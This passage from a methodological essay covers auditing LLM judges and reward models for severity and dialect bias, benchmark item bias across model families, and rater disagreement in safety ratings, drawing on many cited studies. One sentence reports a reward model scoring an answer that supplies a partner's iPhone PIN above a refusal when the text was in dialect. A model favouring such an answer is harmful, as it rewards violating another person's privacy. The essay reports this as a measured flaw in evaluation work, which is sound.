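| Only the people are biased | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Both have the same bias | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The first two rows look the same, so the result for Muslims could mean that language models are oversensitive to these comments or that the annotators overlooked some of the hate in them. The third row is more worrying for an auditor, because a judge that has learned a human bias passes the test.

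The human ratings may well be biased, since Black and white annotators in this corpus rated comments about their two groups differently. The problem isn't limited to this corpus. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study that trained classifiers on five sets of human-labelled tweets. All five classified tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard English.

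Comparing two judges on the same comments removes this uncertainty, because any error in the human values affects both judges equally. If one judge has a term of −0.2 for comments about Black people and another has 0.3, they differ by 0.5 logits however biased the annotators were. The judges' split over comments about Black people is therefore stronger evidence about them than their agreement on comments about Muslims. At least some judges must be biased on the comments about Black people, although we can't tell which from the data.

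The terms are also relative to each judge's own average severity. Suppose a judge has an overall severity of −0.7 and a term of 0.3 for comments about gay people. Its severity for those comments is −0.4, so it still flags them more readily than a rater with severity 0. The result for gay people therefore doesn't mean that the judges tolerate more abuse of gay people than human raters do.

### The essay-scoring audit

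Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined severity in a different setting and specified the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American students. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

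The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Those averages were 219 points apart, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56. On the English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The widest gap among 11 judges will exceed the gap between two people, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

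The human ENEM scores came from websites that correct practice essays and publish one score per essay, so nobody can check how strict those graders were. If they were 50 points too generous, every judge would look 50 points more severe than it is, but the spread between judges would still be 219 points. The judges are probably stricter than people, because all 11 also gave the English essays lower marks than the trained raters did.

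Severity can make a good judge look bad. The typical error of a judge (its root-mean-square error) combines its average offset with its inconsistent errors:

error² = offset² + remaining error².

The last column below uses this formula to remove the offset.

| Judge | Average offset | Correlation with people | Typical error | Error without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 | 180 |
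| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 has the largest uncorrected error of all 12 judges, but the smallest of these four once its severity is corrected. Correction moves Llama 3.3 70B from second best to worst. An evaluator who can collect some human scores for calibration should therefore compare judges after correcting their severity.

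#### Changes between versions and tasks

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed significantly in every one.

| Change of judge | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet line. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points even though their writing hadn't changed. An AI developer who changed judges between two releases of a chatbot could similarly mistake the change in judge for a change in the chatbot's safety.

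Severity didn't carry over between tasks either. After putting the Portuguese and English scores on comparable scales, Sunkavalli flagged five of 11 judges because their severity relative to the other judges had changed. The two sets of essays differ in language, genre, students and graders, so this comparison doesn't show the cause. But on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by nearly as much. Rewording the Portuguese instructions hardly changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe (Kendall's τ of .89, where 1 means the same order), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (.56).

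#### Results that went against the predictions

Several of Sunkavalli's preregistered predictions failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, as measured by weighted kappa. The largest reversal was .029, well below the .107 needed to rule out chance. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge, because the judges' kappas ranged only from .18 to .38 and the test could detect only very large reversals. The result doesn't contradict the table of errors above, which uses a different measure, but Sunkavalli didn't test the reversals in that table for significance.

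Agreement with people changed detectably in four of the five pairs, contrary to another prediction, that updates would change severity but not agreement. An evaluator who tracked only agreement would therefore have had some warning, but no indication of how to correct the scores.

Averaging three scores from the same judge didn't make it as accurate as a second trained human rater. The best judge was more accurate than the second rater on only one of the four sets of English essays. Repeated scores were already very consistent, so averaging them mostly made the same biased score more precise.

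Sunkavalli also tested for a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an essay influences its sub-scores. The planned comparison suggested a stronger halo effect in the judges than in trained human raters, but the two groups scored different essays. When the judges scored the same essays on the same traits as the humans, no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether the judges are more prone to the effect than people.

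#### Calibration with human scores

Sunkavalli then tested whether a small set of human-scored essays could help correct a judge's scores. The simplest method calculates the judge's average offset from the human scores on those essays and subtracts it from all the judge's other scores.

| Human-scored essays | Average error of the judges on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 points |
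| 30 | 162 points |
| 100 | 160 points |

Calibrating on 30 essays gave almost all of the improvement this method can provide. The remaining 160 points of error come from disagreements about individual essays, which subtracting a constant can't fix. With a pass mark of 600, the judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. Calibrating on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

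A constant also fails when a judge is severe only with some essays. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher towards good essays than weak ones. On the third they treated both about the same, and on the fourth they were harsher towards weak essays. If judges are harsher towards good essays, a group that writes better essays on average could lose marks even when the judges don't react to the group itself. This is another reason to match essays on quality before comparing groups.

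### A speech scorer trained on human marks

Neither set of essays included the students' backgrounds, so Sunkavalli couldn't test for bias between groups of students. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already done so in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, using data on 15,000 American school pupils who were learning English. They trained BERT, an early language model, to predict human marks for spoken answers from transcripts. They tested both the human marks and BERT's marks for DIF, with native Spanish speakers as the reference group and speakers of nine other languages or language groups as the focal groups.

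The researchers matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing scores, so bias in the speaking marks couldn't affect the matching. In grades 9 to 12, the human marks of matched groups differed by 0.196 standard deviations on average, which is moderate DIF. With BERT's marks, the difference was only 0.025 larger. An audit that used the human marks as its standard would have found almost no bias in BERT, because nearly all the difference was already in those marks.

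The difference may not be bias, though, because pupils matched on reading and writing can still differ in how well they speak. Accent can't have affected BERT directly, since it used only transcripts, but it may have influenced the human marks that BERT was trained to predict.

### Dialect bias in reward models

Reward models also learn from human judgments. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers converted the prompts and answers into African American English using rules for grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models then picked the better answer less often, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. For example, when a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, one model gave a higher score to a refusal in standard English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN in dialect.

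The researchers also compared the scores of the two versions of each text directly. The results depended on where the texts came from.

| Texts | Version that is a translation | Models scoring standard English higher | Models scoring dialect higher | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, converted by rules | African American English | 17 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Tweets and speech, rewritten by people | Standard English | 6 | 9 | −0.07 |

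The other two models showed no significant difference on the second set. Translation may explain why the rows differ. If translated text scores lower because it sounds less natural, translation would exaggerate the bias against dialect in the first row and hide it in the second. If its effect were equally strong in both, it would cancel out in the average of the two rows, which is about 0.3 against the dialect. This estimate is rough because tweets differ from chatbot answers and the models scored the second set without any prompt.

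A single dialect term may be too simple for reward models. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured standard English on some kinds of task and African American English on others. The average dialect effect across tasks could be close to zero even if the model misjudges dialect speakers on every task.

### When a judge compares two texts

LLM judges show dialect effects too. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 18 of 19 models rated writers of African American English as more toxic on average. However, only 121 of the study's 304 tests across 16 judgments were significant.

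When a judge compares two answers, its overall severity cancels out, but its reaction to a dialect remains and may even grow stronger. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first one at a time and then in pairs. The models generally rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, and the differences were larger in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%.

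An effect size can rise simply because ratings become more consistent. It is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so a difference of 0.3 points gives 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.6 and 0.75 when it is 0.4. But the average distance between the two ratings in a pair also grew, so consistency can't fully explain the increase.

The paired tweets had the same meaning, so the models had little besides dialect to compare. Two chatbot answers usually differ in substance too, so dialect may matter less there. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the bias on about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the results for pairs were mixed. A judge that passes an audit of single ratings can therefore still be biased when it chooses between answers.

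### The steps of a judge audit

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a judge is more severe towards chatbot replies in one dialect than in another. The audit could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect human-scored anchors.** Several people from each dialect group score a set of replies, with enough overlap to estimate their severities. The evaluator checks whether the groups of raters disagree about replies in either dialect. If they do, the evaluator runs the later steps once with each group's scores as the anchor, because averaging the groups would hide the disagreement.

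2. **Balance the replies by group.** Both dialects need the same range of quality, including some clearly unsafe replies. Thirty anchors may be enough to correct a judge's overall severity, but not to compare groups. With errors like those in the essay audit, 50 different essays per group would give a margin of error of 1.96 × 155 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 61 points. Two versions of the same 50 essays would give a margin of only 19 points if the standard deviation of the paired differences were 70. The evaluator should write some of the originals in each dialect, so that translation doesn't always count against the same one.

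3. **Run the judge as it will work in practice.** This means using the same prompt, scale and format, and both display orders if the judge compares answers. The evaluator then repeats the test with small changes to the prompt. Choi and colleagues tried typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms on seven judges, and none gave acceptably reliable ratings on every criterion. The evaluator should also count missing ratings in each group. When *AfriGuard* tested possible judges on unsafe prompts in African languages, up to 70% of the judgments failed or were blocked. If a judge refuses to rate the most dangerous replies in one language, the average for that language will look too safe.

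4. **Estimate the interaction terms.** The model is

   log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings = quality (from people) − item difficulty − judge severity − judge-by-dialect term − threshold.

The evaluator gets margins of error by resampling each reply together with its translation. Including several judges helps because differences between their dialect terms don't depend on the human anchor.

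5. **Repeat the audit after each version change.** The evaluator keeps the replies fixed and has both versions of the judge score them. In the essay audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100. If the paired scores have a standard deviation of 50, the standard error is 11 points with 20 essays and 5 points with 100. The evaluator also needs to compare the versions separately for each dialect. If an update makes the judge 40 points stricter towards one dialect and 40 points more lenient towards the other, its average severity stays the same while the gap between the dialects changes by 80 points.

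## Deciding what a flagged difference means and what to do

A flag on a prompt, a rater or an LLM judge shows that a group difference is larger than chance would easily explain, but not what caused the difference or whether to remove it. Before changing anything, an evaluator should repeat the test on new data, judge the size of the difference, inspect the item without knowing which group it favours, look for a cause, and test that cause by changing the item.

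### Does the difference hold up, and does it matter?

Statistical significance alone doesn't justify any action. With enough data, even a trivial difference is significant, while a comparison of 20 models per group can miss a large one.

The new data should come from base models that had no part in the first analysis. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, show how many findings fail this check. They measured DIF between five families of open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, on five academic benchmarks. They split the models in two, keeping everything from the same uploader in the same half, and took the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half. Only 32% to 39% of these were also in the top 20% in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. The same family had the advantage on 44% to 73% of the items that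 reappeared. Multiplying the two shares for each benchmark shows that only 17% to 28% of the original items replicated in both respects. The DIF was partly real, but an evaluator who deleted items after one analysis would mostly have deleted items that a second analysis wouldn't have picked.

The evaluator should judge the size of a difference by its effect on the total score. A prompt that is 1.2 logits harder for one group can lower that group's pass rate on it from 50% to 23%. On a benchmark of 300 prompts, this changes the total by only 0.09 percentage points. But if 100 of the prompts are each 0.5 logits harder for the same group, the total falls by about 4 percentage points, even if none of the 100 differences is statistically significant. The evaluator should therefore add up the differences over all prompts, including those the test didn't flag.

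### Finding the cause

Reviewers who know which group an item favours can nearly always think of a reason. To prevent this, the evaluator can pair each flagged item with an unflagged one of similar topic and difficulty, and ask which is more likely to favour a group, and why. The reviewers should include members of the groups concerned. A panel of content experts diverse in gender and ethnicity reviews flagged items at ACT, according to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*.

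A blind review may find nothing. Zheng and Yang had two language models label ten yes-or-no content features in 250 pairs of similar items. One item in each pair had high DIF that had replicated, and the other did not have high DIF. No feature reliably distinguished the two kinds of item. One model's largest difference was 9.6 points, for questions about space and time, but the other model's difference on that feature was 0.8 points. Human experts might still notice something subtler.

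Maeda and Lu suggest why reviews of school tests are often inconclusive. They trained language models to predict DIF from the text of an item, then looked for the words that drove the predictions. Many of these words, such as "summarize", only showed which part of the subject the item tested. Girls may write better than boys with the same total score, and the writing items are flagged because there are fewer of them. Nothing is wrong with these items, and deleting them would leave an English test with less writing in it.

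Once reviewers have a possible cause, they have to decide whether it is relevant to the purpose of the test, since ETS's guidelines for fairness reviews treat relevant content as fair. But a word associated with DIF may not be what causes it. Maeda and Lu give the example of the phrase "read the following story", which could be associated with DIF because one group is better at reading stories. In that case, deleting the phrase would leave the DIF unchanged.

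The evaluator can look for the cause of a flagged difference by changing the item. Suppose a prompt that calls a drug by a regional name is 1.2 logits harder in dialect than the anchor items predict. The evaluator writes one version with the drug's common name and another that keeps the regional name but changes an unrelated word, then reruns all the models. If the extra difficulty falls to 0.2 logits with the common name but stays at 1.1 after the unrelated change, the regional name was the cause.

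The method also works on ratings. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) took texts that LLM judges had called unsafe, edited out the features that seemed to explain the verdict, and asked the judges again. Many verdicts changed to safe. However, the model that did the editing sometimes only added a note that the text was fictional, so a changed verdict didn't always confirm the suspected cause. The evaluator should read the edited texts before trusting the result.

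### Why raters disagree

When the flag concerns raters, Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three possible causes: raters may have misunderstood the task, the safety policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding and a clearer policy can fix an ambiguity, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose judgment counts.

The researchers looked for these causes in the DICES safety ratings by fitting simple rules to each rater's answers. Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy didn't clearly address. The analysis used all 123 raters, including 19 whom the DICES team had excluded for poor work, so it may overstate how often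 careful raters misunderstand the task.

Whether groups differ can also depend on the exact question raters are asked. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women were more likely than men to want the same comments removed (33% and 30%), but they didn't rate them as more toxic. An evaluator who asked only about removal could wrongly conclude that women found the comments more toxic.

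A simple check is to ask the same raters again with a clearer question. If the gap between the groups closes, it didn't come from their values.

### Correcting severity or preserving disagreement

If the gap remains, the evaluator must decide whether to remove it from the scores, and researchers disagree about this.

Those who want to remove the effect of rater differences from scores argue that a system's score shouldn't depend on who rated it. Testing companies use large pools of trained raters, many with years of experience. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that AI projects often hire smaller and less well-trained groups, so a few unusual raters can change the result. In many tasks, the rubric also determines the right rating. The rubric for OpenAI's summaries allowed at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy if a summary contained anything that wasn't in the article, so a rater who gives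 a 7 to a summary with an invented detail has made a mistake rather than expressed a point of view.

One reason to preserve disagreement is that some raters know things about harm that others don't. Members of a community may recognise a coded insult, or know that a word that looks like a slur is friendly when they use it among themselves. If they make up a tenth of the raters, they can't win a majority vote on their own, even when they're right. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an earlier argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when few raters belong to the group that a statement targets. Trained experts can also disagree for good reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes their disagreement over the safety of mental health chatbots to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile.

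In practice, the two positions often lead to the same decision. The table shows the share of replies that raters call harmful when 10 of 100 raters belong to a particular community.

| | Community members | Other raters | All 100 raters | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Community members are more sensitive to everything** | | | | |
| System X | 50% | 27% | 29% | 38% |
| System Y | 73% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
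| **Community members recognise coded insults** | | | | |
| System X | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| System Y | 80% | 20% | 26% | 50% |

In the upper half of the table, community members are one logit more sensitive to both systems. X is safer in every column, so correcting for severity can't hide anyone's view of which system is better.

In the lower half, Y uses coded insults that mostly community members recognise. Y looks safer than X when all raters are averaged, but more harmful when the groups are weighted equally. Community members find Y twice as harmful as X. A severity model that estimates an average rater's judgment would score Y near 26% and treat the community's view as rater bias. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that assuming constant severity may be unrealistic for this reason.

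It makes sense to correct a uniform difference when the rubric has an agreed answer, and to keep a difference that depends on content until someone has investigated it. The statistical model can't show which group is right. Investigators can learn more by asking community members to explain what they saw and showing the explanation to the other raters. If the others change their ratings, they lacked information. If they understand the explanation but don't change their ratings, the groups probably differ in values.

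#### Evidence that content matters

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) collected toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three raters from the targeted group and three from outside it rated each post, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. That figure alone is weak evidence of a group difference, because small panels often disagree by chance. If 30% of people consider a post toxic, the majorities of two random panels of three would differ 34% of the time.

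The direction of the differences is more informative. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. If these differences are errors, no single correction for outsiders' severity could fix both. Suvarna and colleagues recommend using the targeted group's ratings as the standard. This is reasonable for their data because they asked whether a post would be toxic *to the targeted group*, which its members are well placed to judge. It would be harder to defend if raters were asked whether a post contains a false claim.

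Uniform and content-specific differences can also occur among the same raters. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 comments about immigration was racist. Their model divided the raters into clusters of six and four, which disagreed mainly about political comments. Raters in the same cluster also had very different thresholds. If a comment was of average severity on the larger cluster's scale, one member of that cluster had a 2% chance of calling it racist and another had a 54% chance. An evaluator could correct for those thresholds and still report a separate score for each cluster. All ten raters had similar backgrounds, so comparing demographic groups would probably have missed the clusters.

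How developers handle disagreement among raters can also affect the models they train. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared several ways of using the same ratings in training. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on the study's scale when the researchers kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, 0.158 when they took a majority vote, and 0.039 when they used only ratings on which everyone agreed. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the smaller reductions from the other two methods seem to come mainly from discarding ratings. Requiring full agreement also leaves fewer examples to train on, which may explain part of its poor result.

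### What each remedy can damage

Rewording a faulty prompt keeps its topic in the benchmark, but the new version needs testing too, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Deleting the prompt is quicker but may remove something the benchmark ought to measure. ACT can lose a whole reading passage if it rejects too many of the passage's questions. On rating forms, merging answer options may be enough. Sachdeva and Boudol describe how the genocide question in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus was reduced from five options to two because raters hadn't used the five as an ordered scale.

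Adjusting for severity can treat a minority's knowledge as bias and remove it from the published score. Publishing the unadjusted scores as well lets readers see what the adjustment changed.

Reporting results by group keeps the disagreement visible, but estimates for small groups are imprecise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that modelling raters by demographic group can also invade their privacy, make groups seem more uniform than they are, and produce stereotypes when data are sparse. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that even comparing a community with outsiders hides disagreement within the community. The evaluator should therefore report each group's spread along with its average. According to research summarised in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), moral values and individual rating habits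 predict safety ratings better than demographics do, but they cost more to collect.

Some decisions, such as whether to release a chatbot, require a single number. If that number is an average, it gives each group a weight, even if the weight depends only on who signed up to rate. An evaluator can instead choose the weights openly, so that others can object to them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data labelling, describes jury learning, in which the evaluator chooses the demographic make-up of a simulated jury and sees how the verdict changes.

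Chen and Lee simulated the effect of such choices on content moderation. In each run, they drew 20 moderators from their respondents and let one of them decide whether to remove each comment. They then measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men among the moderators rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group even when the moderators matched the US population, and about 40% of the moderators had to be lesbian, gay or bisexual for users in that group to get as large a reduction as other users.

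These results don't show which weights are right, because the measure doesn't penalize removing harmless comments. Moderators who deleted everything would achieve a 100% reduction for every group. Part of each group's gain may also be automatic if the moderator who removes a comment is one of the few group members whose ratings define how toxic it is.

### Rescoring benchmarks on items with little DIF

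The other remedy tested at scale is dropping items. In their September 2026 study, Zheng and Yang used models from half of the uploaders to measure each item's DIF between model families. They kept the half of the items with the least DIF, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulties, and rescored the other uploaders' models on them. Because any shorter test changes some rankings, they compared the results with 1,000 random item selections of the same size and mix.

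The overall rankings barely moved. The table also shows the results for near-tied pairs, which are pairs of models from different families and uploaders whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with the full benchmark | Near-tied pairs that changed order, low-DIF items | Same, random items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | .924 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
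| BIG-Bench Hard | .915 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points |
| MMLU | .930 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | .948 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points |
| WinoGrande | .900 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

For nearly tied models on MMLU-Pro, the original order predicted the new order little better than chance. On WinoGrande, DIF had replicated between the two halves, but the ranking changed no more than ordinary sampling would explain, so reproducible DIF doesn't necessarily affect a ranking more than sampling does.

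No family gained on every benchmark. For example, Gemma models gained 2.0 points on average on MMLU but lost 0.5 points on HellaSwag. This makes it unlikely that the original benchmarks all favoured one family.

The size of the effect depends on how the researchers adjusted for ability. With a different statistical model, the excess on MMLU fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points, though the same four benchmarks still showed a significant excess. On those four, near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 points more often with low-DIF items than with random items. DIF between families can't directly explain changes within a family, so choosing low-DIF items must also have changed what the tests measured in some other way.

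#### Why low-DIF items aren't automatically fairer

Suppose a safety benchmark has 100 prompts, 20 of which disguise a harmful request in slang. Models from families P and Q both pass 75% of the other 80 prompts. P's models pass 90% of the slang prompts and Q's pass 60%, because P's developer trained its models to understand slang.

| | All 100 prompts | The 80 low-DIF prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Family P | 78% | 75% |
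| Family Q | 72% | 75% |

If users write in slang, the benchmark should show the six-point difference, which the tie on the right hides. Low-DIF items can also share a bias, since no DIF test can detect an advantage that a family has on every item. Zheng and Yang say that their low-DIF items don't define a better construct or justify removing the others.

Rescoring is more useful as a check on close results. If two systems swap ranks when the evaluator rescores them on the low-DIF items, reporting a tie is safer than choosing the ranking that seems fairer. The study covered academic benchmarks and open-weight models, so the rates for safety benchmarks may differ.

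### A reporting template

A good report gives readers enough information to make their own decision under different assumptions. The example below uses invented numbers for the prompt with the regional drug name.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the score | Whether chatbots refuse harmful requests that they have understood |
| Groups and sample | 120 models from 30 base models, each answering 300 prompts in standard English (reference) and in a dialect (focal) |
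| Anchor | 40 prompts that dialect speakers chose before the analysis; another set of 40 gives similar results |
| Number of tests and flags | 260 prompts tested and 12 flagged, with the expected share of false flags limited to 5% |
| Size | Prompt 87 is 1.2 logits harder in dialect (95% interval 0.5 to 1.9), which lowers the total dialect score by 0.09 points |
| Replication | 1.0 logits harder for 60 models from other base models |
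| Blind review | Three of four reviewers chose prompt 87 over its unflagged partner, and all three named the regional word |
| Test of the cause | 0.2 logits harder with the drug's common name, 1.1 after an unrelated change |
| Raters | 20 dialect speakers and 20 others, in changing pairs; the groups differ by the same amount on every kind of prompt |
| Safe replies in dialect | 81% before and 82% after adjusting for severity; 80% according to dialect speakers and 82% according to others |
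| Group weights | Equal, chosen before the analysis |
| Decision | Reword prompt 87 and publish the totals with the old and new versions |
| Unresolved | The causes of the other 11 flags, and whether the dialect makes all the prompts harder |
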